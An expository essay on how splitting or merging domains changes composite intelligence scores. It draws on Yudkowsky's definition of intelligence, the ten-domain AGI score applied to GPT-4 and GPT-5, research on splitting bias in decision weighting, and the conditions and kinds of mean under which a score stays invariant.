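# Invariance of intelligence scores under splitting and merging of domains

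## Why intelligence is scored across domains

An intelligence score is a single number that sums up how well an agent (a person, an animal or a computer program) performs on many different tasks. To compute one, people usually sort the tasks into domains, such as chess, language and navigation, then score the agent on each domain and take an average. The result depends on how they divide the tasks. Splitting chess into three domains, for openings, middlegames and endgames, makes chess count three times in a plain average, although the agent plays no differently. A score has split-merge invariance if dividing the same tasks into domains differently leaves it unchanged.

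If one domain were enough to measure intelligence, scores would not depend on how domains are split or merged. A chess rating needs no list of domains, but few people would accept it as a measure of intelligence. In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a definition of intelligence that explains why, and readers who discussed it quickly found it hard to say what a domain is.

### Efficient cross-domain optimization

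Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He set out the idea in three blog posts, dated 27, 28 and 29 October 2008 in the GreaterWrong archive (2008).

Optimization here means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. To measure it, one needs that order and a list of the possible outcomes. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. The fraction gives the size of the target that the agent hit, and it equals the chance that a random pick would have done as well. A logarithm turns the fraction into bits:

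optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a small example with eight possible outcomes. If the agent achieves the second best, two of the eight outcomes are at least as good, a fraction of 1/4, so the optimization power is 2 bits. If it achieves the best, the fraction is 1/8 and the power is 3 bits. Each further bit halves the target, and Yudkowsky (2008) notes in *Optimization* that an agent with 20 bits can hit a target of about one in a million.

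An agent can have a lot of optimization power without reaching the best possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange its atoms would produce something drivable, so designing one takes a lot of optimization power, even though faster and safer cars are possible.

Outside small, formal problems, nobody can list all the outcomes, so one needs a measure, which is a rule that assigns a size to every set of outcomes. A reader asked Yudkowsky how he would choose this measure, since real solutions do not come in separate units that one can count. Yudkowsky held that exact figures are unattainable for most real problems and treated optimization power as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

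A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Toby raised a more awkward case below Yudkowsky's post of 29 October 2008, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. In the first of two problems, an agent has to output ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits have to form a music file of a pleasant song. Vastly more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, yet the song is much harder to produce, since a few lines of code solve the first problem. Yudkowsky answered that the first problem looks trivial only because a human sees the short program at once. It would be the harder of the two for a process that tries strings at random and learns only whether each one passes.

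The answer justifies using bits to measure target size. It also means that comparing bits from different domains does not show which achievement was more difficult. If an agent's bits in chess were added to its bits in music, the domain with the larger space of outcomes would dominate the total, so a single score for both requires putting the results on a common scale first.

### Efficiency and breadth

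The definition includes the word "efficient" because target size doesn't reflect the resources used to hit the target. One reader of *Optimization* pointed out that if time and effort don't count, the best method is usually to try every possibility. Natural selection comes close to this. It has produced remarkable organisms by running an enormous number of real experiments over billions of years, and Yudkowsky did not want a definition under which it was as clever as a human engineer. He therefore suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used.

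Yudkowsky soon conceded that the division was naive. Suppose one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The quotients are equal, but he thought in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that the second mind was probably better designed. He was willing to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds cannot be ranked. Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, still adopted the quotient as a working definition, while granting that it was imprecise.

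The remaining term is "cross-domain". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had enormous optimization power over positions on a chessboard and none over anything else. Yudkowsky remarked that Kasparov could have kicked the computer off the table if the rules had allowed him any means of winning. This would have taken very little optimization, but Deep Blue could not have defended against it because it could not model that domain. Animals have similar limits. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work, whereas a human who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure inside it.

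GreaterWrong's *General intelligence*, a later encyclopedia entry, also argues that an agent with wider competence has more ways to reach the same goal. Its example is AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. A night-time prank call to a human opponent might improve AlphaGo's chances the next day, but AlphaGo could never plan one, because it plans only in legal Go moves and cannot learn about telephones or sleep.

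Yudkowsky told a reader that he did not equate intelligence with bits of optimization power in one arbitrary domain. He also rejected chess strength as a measure because he thought a definition should give credit for creative shortcuts. His view was close to that of the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence through success "in a wide range of environments".

The range of domains cannot include everything. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no method does better than others across all conceivable problems, and Yudkowsky accepted that humans are general only over some of them. Toby asked which set of problem domains he had in mind and whether he could give an example. "Cross-domain" means more than one domain, but anyone who wants a score also needs to know which domains to include and how much each one counts.

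### What the readers objected to

The economist Robin Hanson was the most persistent critic. He thought that dividing by resources made little sense and recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how a system's output on a particular task depends on its inputs and features. Such a function can show how much the output rises when one input or feature changes and the others stay fixed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains the longer argument that the two men began that autumn about how fast AI systems might improve themselves.

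Hanson said the hard part was to abstract well, which meant collapsing diverse tasks into aggregates of similar tasks, doing the same for inputs and features, and then identifying which features count as "intelligence". Researchers who study how people's output varies with IQ find this difficult even though they compare members of a single species on familiar kinds of work. Hanson did not see how to extend the method to arbitrary systems on a very wide range of tasks.

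Yudkowsky's reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, was mainly about value. He wrote that economists can compare unlike goods because markets put prices on them, but that this only leaves valuation to somebody else, such as a hedge fund. Information is especially hard to price, because a second copy of a file adds almost nothing to the first. He also distrusted any fixed breakdown of an economy or a mind into intermediate tasks, since a creative agent may find a way to skip some of them.

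These are reasonable objections to production functions, but they don't address Hanson's point about grouping tasks, which applies equally to Yudkowsky's own definition. The comparison with prices is still useful. Prices determine how much a tonne of steel counts against a tonne of wheat. In an intelligence score, weights determine how much chess ability counts against language ability, but there is no market in these abilities to set the weights.

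Another commenter, Infotropism2, could not see offhand how to characterize different domains mathematically, and thought that one could define arbitrary domains anyway. Infotropism2 made the point tentatively and without an argument, but it is easy to support. For example, someone could declare chess with the white pieces one domain and chess with the black pieces another.

A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* felt that the domain was getting too little attention. Games range from fair roulette, where intelligence cannot affect the result, through blackjack, where it helps a little, to chess and Go, where it matters a great deal. Agents of every level do equally well at fair roulette in the long run, so including it in an average over domains would pull all their scores towards the same number without providing any information about the agents.

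Yudkowsky's definition contains no rule for counting domains. Some comparisons do not need one, since an agent that does at least as well as Deep Blue at chess with the same resources, and can also drive a car, is more intelligent than Deep Blue however domains are counted. But most interesting comparisons are between agents with different strengths, and in those the way domains are counted can decide which agent scores higher.

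### The score and an example

A few terms need fixed meanings from here on.

- A task is one specific thing on which one can score an agent, such as winning a given chess endgame.
- A domain is a set of tasks that the person who makes the score reports and weights as one unit.
- An ability is an underlying capacity of the agent. Observers infer it from performance, and several tasks may draw on it.
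- A weight is the share of the total score that a task or domain contributes. All the weights sum to 1.

Domains and abilities are easy to confuse because people use words like "language" for both. A domain is a set of tasks that someone has grouped under one heading. An ability, if there is such a thing, belongs to the agent and doesn't depend on how the tasks are grouped. For example, planning several steps ahead might help an agent both play chess and find its way through a city, in which case the agent would be using one ability in two domains.

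Suppose there are n domains. Write s₁ for the agent's score on the first, s₂ for its score on the second and so on, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights. The total score S is a weighted sum:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

If all domains have equal weight, each weight is 1/n and S is the ordinary average.

The formula makes sense only if the domain scores share a scale. Yudkowsky raised a related difficulty when he considered defining intelligence as the average utility a system achieves, where utility is a number for how much the system values an outcome. Multiplying all of a system's utilities by five, or adding three to each, does not change its preferences, so the raw utilities of two systems are not comparable. In the example below, we score every result from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success), take that scale as given, and focus on the weights.

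Consider two agents, A and B, and three domains.

| | Chess | Language | Navigation | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.567 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.600 |

Agent A is excellent at chess and mediocre in the other two domains. Agent B is poor at chess and good in the other two. If each domain has a weight of 1/3, A scores (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.567 and B scores (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.600, so B's score is slightly higher.

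A small change in the weights can reverse B's lead, even if neither agent improves at anything. A overtakes B once the weight on chess passes about 0.37, not far above its current 0.333, as long as language and navigation share the remaining weight equally. For example, if chess has a weight of 0.5 and the other domains have 0.25 each, A scores 0.650 and B scores 0.525.

Equal weights are neutral only between the domains on a particular list, and somebody had to decide that chess, language and navigation should each count as one domain.

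Some decisions about whether two tasks belong to the same domain look easy. Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, gives the example of reasoning about blue cars and reasoning about red cars. Few people would call these separate domains, because an agent that has learned one needs little or no further learning for the other. The entry predicts much more disagreement about whether an AI system that is good at designing cars would be close to designing airplanes. It describes such judgements as theory-laden, meaning that they depend on what one already believes about how minds work. Chess, language and navigation are more like this second example. It is unclear whether chess is one domain or several, whether language and navigation are separate, and what should count as one domain in general.

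## How splitting and merging change a score

Splitting chess into openings, middlegames and endgames gives a list of five domains, each with a weight of 1/5. Agent A scores 0.9 on each of the three new domains and agent B scores 0.3 on each, just as they did on chess as a whole. A's overall score is now (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 5 = 0.70, and B's is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 5 = 0.48. A now leads by a wide margin, although B led narrowly on the old list.

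This happens even if the three parts of chess have different scores. If A scored 1.0 on openings, 0.9 on middlegames and 0.8 on endgames, these would still add up to 2.7, and A's total would still be 0.70. The total changes because splitting chess raises its combined weight from 1/3 to 3/5.

Merging can have the same effect. If someone combines language and navigation into one domain and scores it by their average, the weight of chess rises to 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. These weights put A ahead in the earlier example, but here the list's entry for chess hasn't changed.

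### Listing one domain many times

Take a list of n domains with equal weights. Replace domain i with k entries that all have its score sᵢ, and write M for the agent's average score on the other n − 1 domains. The new list has k + n − 1 entries. The k entries add k × sᵢ to the sum and the remaining ones add (n − 1) × M, so the total score is

Sₖ = (k × sᵢ + (n − 1) × M) ÷ (k + n − 1)

Subtracting sᵢ from both sides gives

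Sₖ − sᵢ = (n − 1) × (M − sᵢ) ÷ (k + n − 1)

The numerator of this fraction does not depend on k, and the denominator grows without limit as k grows. The difference between the total and sᵢ, the agent's score on domain i, therefore shrinks towards zero. In the running example, n is 3 and the repeated domain is chess.

| Times chess appears on the list | Weight of chess | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
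| 1 | 0.333 | 0.567 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.480 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.817 | 0.375 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.890 | 0.309 |

Chess is A's best domain and B's worst, so repeating it raises A's total towards 0.9 and lowers B's towards 0.3. Repeating language instead lowers A's total towards 0.4 and raises B's towards 0.8. An evaluator can therefore raise an agent's score by splitting its best domain, or lower it by splitting its worst.

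One can also repeat several domains, each a different number of times. The weight of a domain is then its number of entries divided by the length of the list. A long enough list can approximate any set of weights as closely as one likes, so anyone who can choose the list can in effect choose the weights, even under a rule that every domain counts equally. Merging is less powerful, because merging everything except chess into a single domain raises the weight of chess only to 1/2, and raising it further requires splitting chess.

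Whether the ranking changes depends on where each agent is ahead. Suppose A leads B by 0.6 on chess but trails by 0.4 on language and 0.3 on navigation, a total deficit of 0.7. B ranks higher when chess is listed once, but A ranks higher when it is listed twice, because A's lead on the two chess entries is 1.2. Repetition cannot put an agent behind one that it matches or beats in every domain, but it can widen or narrow the gap between them.

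### A published score with ten domains

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a score of this kind for AI systems. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their score runs from 0% to 100%, with 100% signifying AGI. It covers ten domains worth 10% each, and each domain has two to ten parts with their own smaller shares. They tested two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

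| Domain | Number of parts | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 5 | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 4 | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 5 | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 5 | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 4 | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 2 | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 4 | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 5 | 0% | 6% |
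| Speed | 10 | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 47 | 27% | 57% |

Storage means retaining new information from recent experience, such as the name of a person the system met yesterday. Retrieval means recalling stored information quickly and without making things up. GPT-5 earned 0 of the 10 percentage points for storage and 4 of the 10 for retrieval.

If the two were a single memory domain, GPT-5 would have earned 4 of 20 points on it, or 20%. Averaging this with its results on the other eight domains gives a total of 61.1%. The table below shows this and other ways to regroup the same results. Hendrycks and colleagues reported only the total in the first row; the others are new calculations from the published domain and part scores. Each calculation expresses every domain as a percentage of its own maximum, weights all the domains on the new list equally, and scores a merged domain as the average of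 the domains it replaces.

| List of domains | Number of domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 | 27.0% | 57.0% |
| Storage and retrieval merged | 9 | 27.8% | 61.1% |
| Storage, retrieval and working memory merged | 8 | 28.8% | 64.6% |
| The five parts of general knowledge listed separately | 14 | 42.1% | 66.4% |
| The three parts of storage listed separately | 12 | 22.5% | 47.5% |
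| The ten parts of speed listed separately | 19 | 28.4% | 44.2% |
| All 47 parts listed separately | 47 | 27.0% | 53.7% |

GPT-5's total ranges from 44.2% to 66.4% depending on how the domains are split or merged, even though its abilities stay the same. Some of these lists are more natural than others. When the parts of speed are separate domains, simple reaction time counts as much as mathematics, which few people would want. General knowledge consists of commonsense, science, social science, history and culture, and it would not be strange to treat science and history as separate domains. Splitting general knowledge into its five parts helps GPT-4 most, raising its total by 15 points, because it had full marks on four of them and scored little elsewhere.

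The same change to the list of domains can also move two models' totals in opposite directions. Splitting speed raises GPT-4's total slightly and lowers GPT-5's by almost 13 points, even though both models scored 30% on speed (3 of the 10 available points). By the limit formula, a total moves towards the score on the repeated domain, and 30% is slightly above GPT-4's average on the other nine domains (26.7%) but far below GPT-5's (60%).

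In the last row, where every part is a separate domain, both totals are close to the published ones. Splitting everything gives speed and knowledge more weight and memory retrieval less, and these changes happen to largely cancel out given the two models' particular strengths and weaknesses. A model with full marks on speed and zero on everything else would go from 10% to 21%, because speed makes up 10 of the 47 parts.

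GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain and every part, so none of the lists could put GPT-4 ahead. But the size of GPT-5's lead depends on the list. It is 30 points in the published totals, 15.8 points if the parts of speed count as separate domains, and 35.8 points if the three memory domains become one. The rate of AI improvement between 2023 and 2025 implied by the published totals therefore depends partly on how the domains were divided.

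A system with full marks in every part scores 100% however one divides the parts, so splitting and merging don't affect the definition of AGI as a perfect score. The problem is with every score between 0% and 100%, which is supposed to show how far a system still has to go.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that their weights are one of many possible configurations and that the results depend on such choices, and they recommend publishing a system's scores on all ten domains alongside the total. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and so has a form of amnesia that isn't visible in the total. (A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would give this system zero.) They chose equal weights to "prioritize breadth", but what counts as breadth then depends on how their list divides abilities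 into domains. If a list had five kinds of knowledge and one kind of memory, a system that knew a great deal but remembered nothing new would look broad.

### One memory ability or two

The ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to go together across people. It has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The theory could settle how many domains to list if it fixed the number of broad abilities, but its treatment of memory suggests that it doesn't.

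Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, summarize a version of the theory by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. McGrew's table lists sixteen broad abilities, including "long-term storage and retrieval". If storage and retrieval are counted together in this way, GPT-5's total would be closer to 61% than to 57%. Jolakoski and colleagues call this the "older combined" factor, which implies that later accounts separate the two. Yet Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, describes storage and retrieval as a single broad ability in the theory. He separates them in his own scoring scheme because storing information and finding it again are different processes, and he says that this division is his own and does not come from the theory's statistics.

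Both positions have some merit. A system may be able to retrieve a vast stock of facts but unable to learn a new one, as GPT-5's results illustrate, and a single memory score would hide that. This is a reason to report storage and retrieval separately, but not to give memory twice the weight of mathematics.

McGrew's table separates processing speed from reaction and decision speed, while the AI score has a single speed domain. Hendrycks and colleagues' list therefore has one more memory domain than his table and one fewer speed domain. Both have ten entries if we leave out six abilities in McGrew's table that are mainly physical, sensory or tied to special subjects. To restore his division, we would merge storage with retrieval and split speed in two. One speed domain could hold the five search, comparison, reading, writing and arithmetic parts, and the other could hold the remaining five,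 which are mostly reaction and judgement times. With both changes, GPT-5 would score 58% and GPT-4 28%. The merger raises GPT-5's total, and the split reverses most of that increase.

Jolakoski and colleagues needed far fewer domains because their mathematical model of how AI use might change human thinking has only two human variables. These are fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (learned knowledge and skill). To compare machines with people, they sorted eight of the ten AI domains into these two groups and left out visual and auditory processing. GPT-5 scores 46.7% on the fluid group, which contains reasoning, working memory, and speed. It scores 66.0% on the crystallized group, which contains general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, storage, and retrieval.

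They describe this as a simplification for the model, and say that most of these abilities are separate in the theory itself. They also tested how much the sorting affects their benchmark, which is the ratio of a combined machine score to a combined human score. The ratio is 0.543 in the version they adopted. Adding vision and hearing to one group or the other changes it only to 0.550 or 0.516. Moving storage and retrieval from the crystallized group to the fluid one raises it to 0.658, and dropping them raises it to 0.719.

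Dropping domains removes tasks from the score, so it is not splitting or merging. Moving storage and retrieval from the crystallized group to the fluid group changes only the grouping. If the total were a plain average of the two groups, this move would raise GPT-5's total from 56.3% to 66.3%. Its poor memory results lower the crystallized average more than the fluid average, because it was nearly perfect in the other three crystallized domains and already mediocre in the fluid ones.

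### Whether expert weights escape the problem

Splitting or merging domains changes the score so much in these examples because every domain has the same weight. One could instead ask experts how much each domain should count. Reynolds objects that equal weights amount to a strong claim that all abilities matter equally, and so are not neutral. His illustrative weights, which draw partly on data about human abilities, include 14% for reasoning, 6% for speed, and 7% each for storage and retrieval.

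Weights like these can keep a score the same under splitting and merging if they add up correctly. Someone who merges storage and retrieval has to give the merged domain 14%, and someone who splits chess has to divide its weight among the parts. This is easy for an expert who starts from one list and adjusts it to get the other. It is less clear what weights an expert would choose after seeing only one of the lists. An expert who had never thought of storage and retrieval as separate might give memory 14%, or might give it 8%, as Reynolds does for vision and for hearing.

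Decision analysts have tested how people weight an objective when it is split into parts. These analysts help people choose between options, such as jobs or energy policies, by listing the objectives that matter, giving each a weight and scoring every option on each objective. The objectives often form a tree, in which broad objectives branch into more specific attributes. If people's weights were consistent, a branch would have the same total weight however many attributes it was split into.

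Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found that people gave an objective significantly more weight when it was split into more attributes. Their participants were 256 graduate students at a business school in Aachen, according to *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), and the decision concerned a future job. The three objectives were always the same, but the total number of attributes describing them varied from three to six. The effect appeared with several ways of obtaining the weights, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers worked the weights out from judgements of whole options than when people weighted the attributes one by one. Weber and colleagues thought that attributes were more noticeable and came to mind more easily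 when they were spelled out.

This tendency is known as splitting bias. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed fifteen studies of weighting biases, five of which focused on splitting bias, and report that every experiment on splitting found a difference between the weights of split and unsplit objectives. Warning people does not reliably prevent the bias. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training could remove it in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system, with 30 participants who included students, local citizens, experts and summer residents. Marttunen and colleagues cite this study as one of two in which the bias persisted despite instructions to avoid it.

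In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) offer the explanation that people start by giving every item the same weight and then adjust towards what they really think, but not far enough. In the running example, an expert who believes that chess, language and navigation deserve 1/3 each would start from 1/5 for each of the five listed domains, which gives the three parts of chess 0.60 between them. The right adjustment would bring this down to 0.333. If the expert goes only halfway, chess ends up with 0.467, and A beats B by 0.633 to 0.540. B stays ahead only if the expert makes at least 87% of the full adjustment, so even a fairly careful expert could reverse the ranking by accident.

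There are reasons to be cautious about the experiments. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) points out that an average over a large group does not describe any individual in it. Averages also drift towards even weights. If half the participants care almost only about salary and the other half almost only about free time, the average weights will be about equal although nobody holds that view. Group averages therefore cannot show how many people are biased or how strongly. But if everyone kept the weight of a branch constant, the average would stay constant too. A shift in the average would also matter to anyone who averages the weights of a panel of experts, whichever experts caused it.

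A second doubt is whether the bias matters outside the laboratory, since most of the experiments used students and hypothetical decisions. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000), in *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, were surprised to find no reports of such biases from real applications, though they suspected that practitioners had ignored the risk. Marttunen and colleagues later examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions. Their results mostly agreed with the earlier research, and they concluded that the structure of the tree can substantially influence the weights. They found no evidence that people tend to give all objectives equal weights, which does not fit well with the idea that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. The study also compared different decisions, each with its own tree, so it isolates the effect of the tree less cleanly than an experiment can. Nobody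 in any of these studies was weighting domains of intelligence, so extending the results from decisions about jobs and lakes to domains such as chess and language is an inference, although the task of dividing 100% among the items on a list is the same.

Changing the procedure may help more than warning people. In most of the splitting experiments, participants weighted all the detailed attributes at once. They could instead weight the broad objectives first and then divide each one's weight among its parts. An expert would set the weight of chess before deciding how much of it goes to openings, so splitting openings later could not change the weight of chess. This works best if the expert has not yet seen the parts. Marttunen and colleagues describe researchers who hid the detailed objectives until participants had weighted the main ones, so that branches with more detail would not attract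 extra weight.

Even then, somebody has to decide which objectives are the main ones. In experiments reviewed by Marttunen and colleagues, people gave an objective more weight when it appeared higher in the tree. For example, they gave two separate objectives at the top more combined weight than a single heading that covered both. An intelligence score involves the same choice when it treats storage and retrieval as two domains or memory as one.

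## What a score must satisfy to be invariant

The participants in the weighting experiments had no rule for how the weights of the parts should relate to the weight of the whole. A simple rule for this exists, and it keeps a score from changing when someone redraws the boundaries around a fixed set of tasks. It does not keep the score from changing when someone adds tasks, which can change it just as much.

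### Redrawing boundaries and adding copies

Split-merge invariance concerns only the boundaries between domains, whereas copy invariance requires that the score not change when someone adds tasks that test nothing new. People often confuse the two because splitting chess into several domains and adding more chess tasks both tend to make chess count for more.

Suppose that chess, language and navigation contain three tasks each, and that each agent does equally well on all three tasks within a domain. If each of the nine tasks has a weight of 1/9, and a domain's weight is the sum of its tasks' weights, the score has split-merge invariance. A scores 0.567 and B scores 0.600 no matter how the nine tasks are sorted into domains.

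If we now add three chess tasks that copy the existing ones, such as the same endgames with the board mirrored left to right, six of the twelve tasks are chess and each task has a weight of 1/12. A then scores 0.650 and B scores 0.525. Grouping the tasks differently still doesn't change the scores, but adding the copies has reversed the ranking.

A rule can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose it deletes every copy and then takes a plain average over domains. Mirrored endgames cannot change its scores. But openings, middlegames and endgames are different tasks, so the rule keeps all three, and listing them as separate domains again gives A 0.70 and B 0.48.

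Split-merge invariance is also much easier to check, because it takes only arithmetic on the weights. Checking copy invariance requires someone to decide whether two tasks test the same thing.

### Weights that add up

Write w for the weight of chess and s for an agent's score on it. Replace chess with three parts that have weights v₁, v₂ and v₃ and scores t₁, t₂ and t₃, and leave the other domains alone. The total stays the same if chess contributes as much as before:

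w × s = v₁t₁ + v₂t₂ + v₃t₃

This has to hold for every possible agent, including one with a perfect score on every chess task. That agent scores 1 on chess as a whole and 1 on each part, so the equation becomes w = v₁ + v₂ + v₃. The weights of the parts must sum to the weight of the whole. Dividing the original equation by w then gives

s = (v₁/w)t₁ + (v₂/w)t₂ + (v₃/w)t₃

so the score on chess must be the mean of the scores on its parts, weighted by each part's share of w. If both conditions hold, the total cannot change.

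In the running example, chess has a weight of 1/3, so if it is split into three equal parts, each part gets 1/9. A's total is then (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) ÷ 9 + (0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.567, and B's is 0.600, as on the original list. If language and navigation are instead merged into one domain, that domain gets a weight of 2/3, and B's score of 0.75 on it again gives a total of 0.600.

The condition on the domain's score is easy to overlook when the parts have unequal weights. Suppose A scores 1.0 on openings, 0.9 on middlegames and 0.8 on endgames, and an evaluator gives openings half of chess's weight and the other two parts a quarter each. The parts' weights add up to the weight of chess, and A's total is now 0.575. The merged list gives the same total only if A's chess score is the weighted average of the parts, 0.925. An evaluator who reports the plain average, 0.9, will get a different total.

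The ten-domain AGI score already includes the weights needed for invariance. Speed has ten parts, and Hendrycks and colleagues give each part 1% of the total. Listing these parts as ten separate domains, still worth 1% each, would leave GPT-5's score at 57%. The regrouped totals in the previous section did not use these weights.

Two people may also split the same domain in different ways. One might divide chess into openings, middlegames and endgames, and the other into games played as white and games played as black. To compare their lists, one has to weight each of the six combinations, such as endgames played as white. Both lists then produce the same total if each adds up the weights of the same six pieces. With enough different ways of splitting, the pieces shrink to single tasks, so the weights have to come from a base measure, a weighting of the tasks that somebody fixes before dividing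 them into domains.

Additivity does not determine those weights. If chess gets 1/2 and its parts get 1/6 each, A leads under every regrouping. The resulting score is as invariant as the original but ranks the agents in the opposite order.

### Other kinds of average

Some critics of plain averages want a score that punishes weak spots more heavily. One option is the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. It gives A 0.524 and B 0.552 in the running example. To see which averages allow regrouping at all, one can use a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo proved independently in 1930. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, states it for a rule that turns any number of scores into a single one and has five properties:

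- It is continuous, so a tiny change in a score cannot make the result jump.
- It is symmetric, so the order of the scores doesn't matter.
- It is consistent, so the mean of several identical scores is that same score.
- It is strictly increasing, so raising any one score raises the result.
- It is decomposable, so one can replace every score in a group with the group's own mean without changing the result.

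Every rule with these properties is a quasi-arithmetic mean. To compute one, apply some continuous, strictly increasing or decreasing function f to each score, take the ordinary average, and then undo f:

M = f⁻¹( (f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₙ)) ÷ n )

If f(s) = s, M is the ordinary average. If f is the logarithm, M is the geometric mean. If f(s) = 1/s, M is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more than the geometric mean. *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity* (Kiss and Shulman, 2026) shows that continuity follows from the other properties, so the list need not include it.

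Decomposability is the property that matters for splitting and merging. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) explains that some values can be altered without changing the overall mean, as long as their partial mean stays the same. For example, A's average over the five-entry list is the same whether its chess parts are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.9 each. But there must still be three chess entries, since replacing them with a single 0.9 lowers the average. Keeping the number of entries is the unweighted equivalent of requiring the parts' weights to add up to the weight of the whole. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) extends the theorem to means in which each entry has its own weight.

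Some familiar averages fail, including the median (the middle value), which *Means and covariance functions for geostatistical compositional data* (2015) lists among the most widely used summaries. The median of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 is 0.7. The first three values have a median of 0.2, but replacing each of them with 0.2 lowers the median of the whole list to 0.2.

For a quasi-arithmetic mean with weights, the derivation for chess goes through as before, with f(s) in place of s. The weights of the parts must still sum to the weight of the whole. The score on the domain now has to satisfy

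f(s) = (v₁/w)f(t₁) + (v₂/w)f(t₂) + (v₃/w)f(t₃)

which means that it has to be the same kind of mean as the total. An evaluator who takes geometric means across domains must also take them within domains.

Mixing the ordinary average with the geometric mean changes scores even when the weights are right. Suppose someone merges chess and language into one domain with a weight of 2/3, scores it by the ordinary average, and then takes the weighted geometric mean of the two resulting domains. B's score on the merged domain is 0.55, and its total rises from 0.552 to 0.596. Low scores pull the geometric mean down more, so the ordinary average of unequal numbers is always higher, and merging this way can raise a total but never lower it.

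GPT-5's results show how large the effect can be. The geometric mean of its ten domain scores is 0 because its score for memory storage is 0. Merging storage and retrieval by taking their ordinary average gives a domain score of 20%, so no zero remains. The geometric mean of the nine domains is then 53.6% if they are weighted equally, and still 48.5% if the merged domain gets its proper weight of 20%.

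The same thing happens inside the published domains, since each domain score is a weighted arithmetic mean of its parts. GPT-5 scored zero on at least one part of seven of the ten domains, but memory storage is the only domain where its total score is zero. That zero makes the geometric mean of the ten domains zero, whereas the zero for avoiding made-up answers is averaged with the other parts of its domain and has no such effect.

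### A measure of coherence

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) proposes a score that combines many kinds of mean. He objects that an ordinary average lets excellence in one domain make up for complete failure in another. He thinks general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential domain, much as the weakest component can limit an engineered system.

His measure uses power means, which raise each score to a power p, take the average, and then take the pth root:

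Mₚ = ( (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n )^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The formula has no value at p = 0, where the geometric mean fills the gap. Lower values of p give low scores more influence. Fourati does not choose one value. He computes Mₚ for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve:

coherence score = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

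He first raises any score below one millionth to one millionth so that a single zero doesn't make half of the curve collapse. He describes this floor as the smallest competence a test could detect.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

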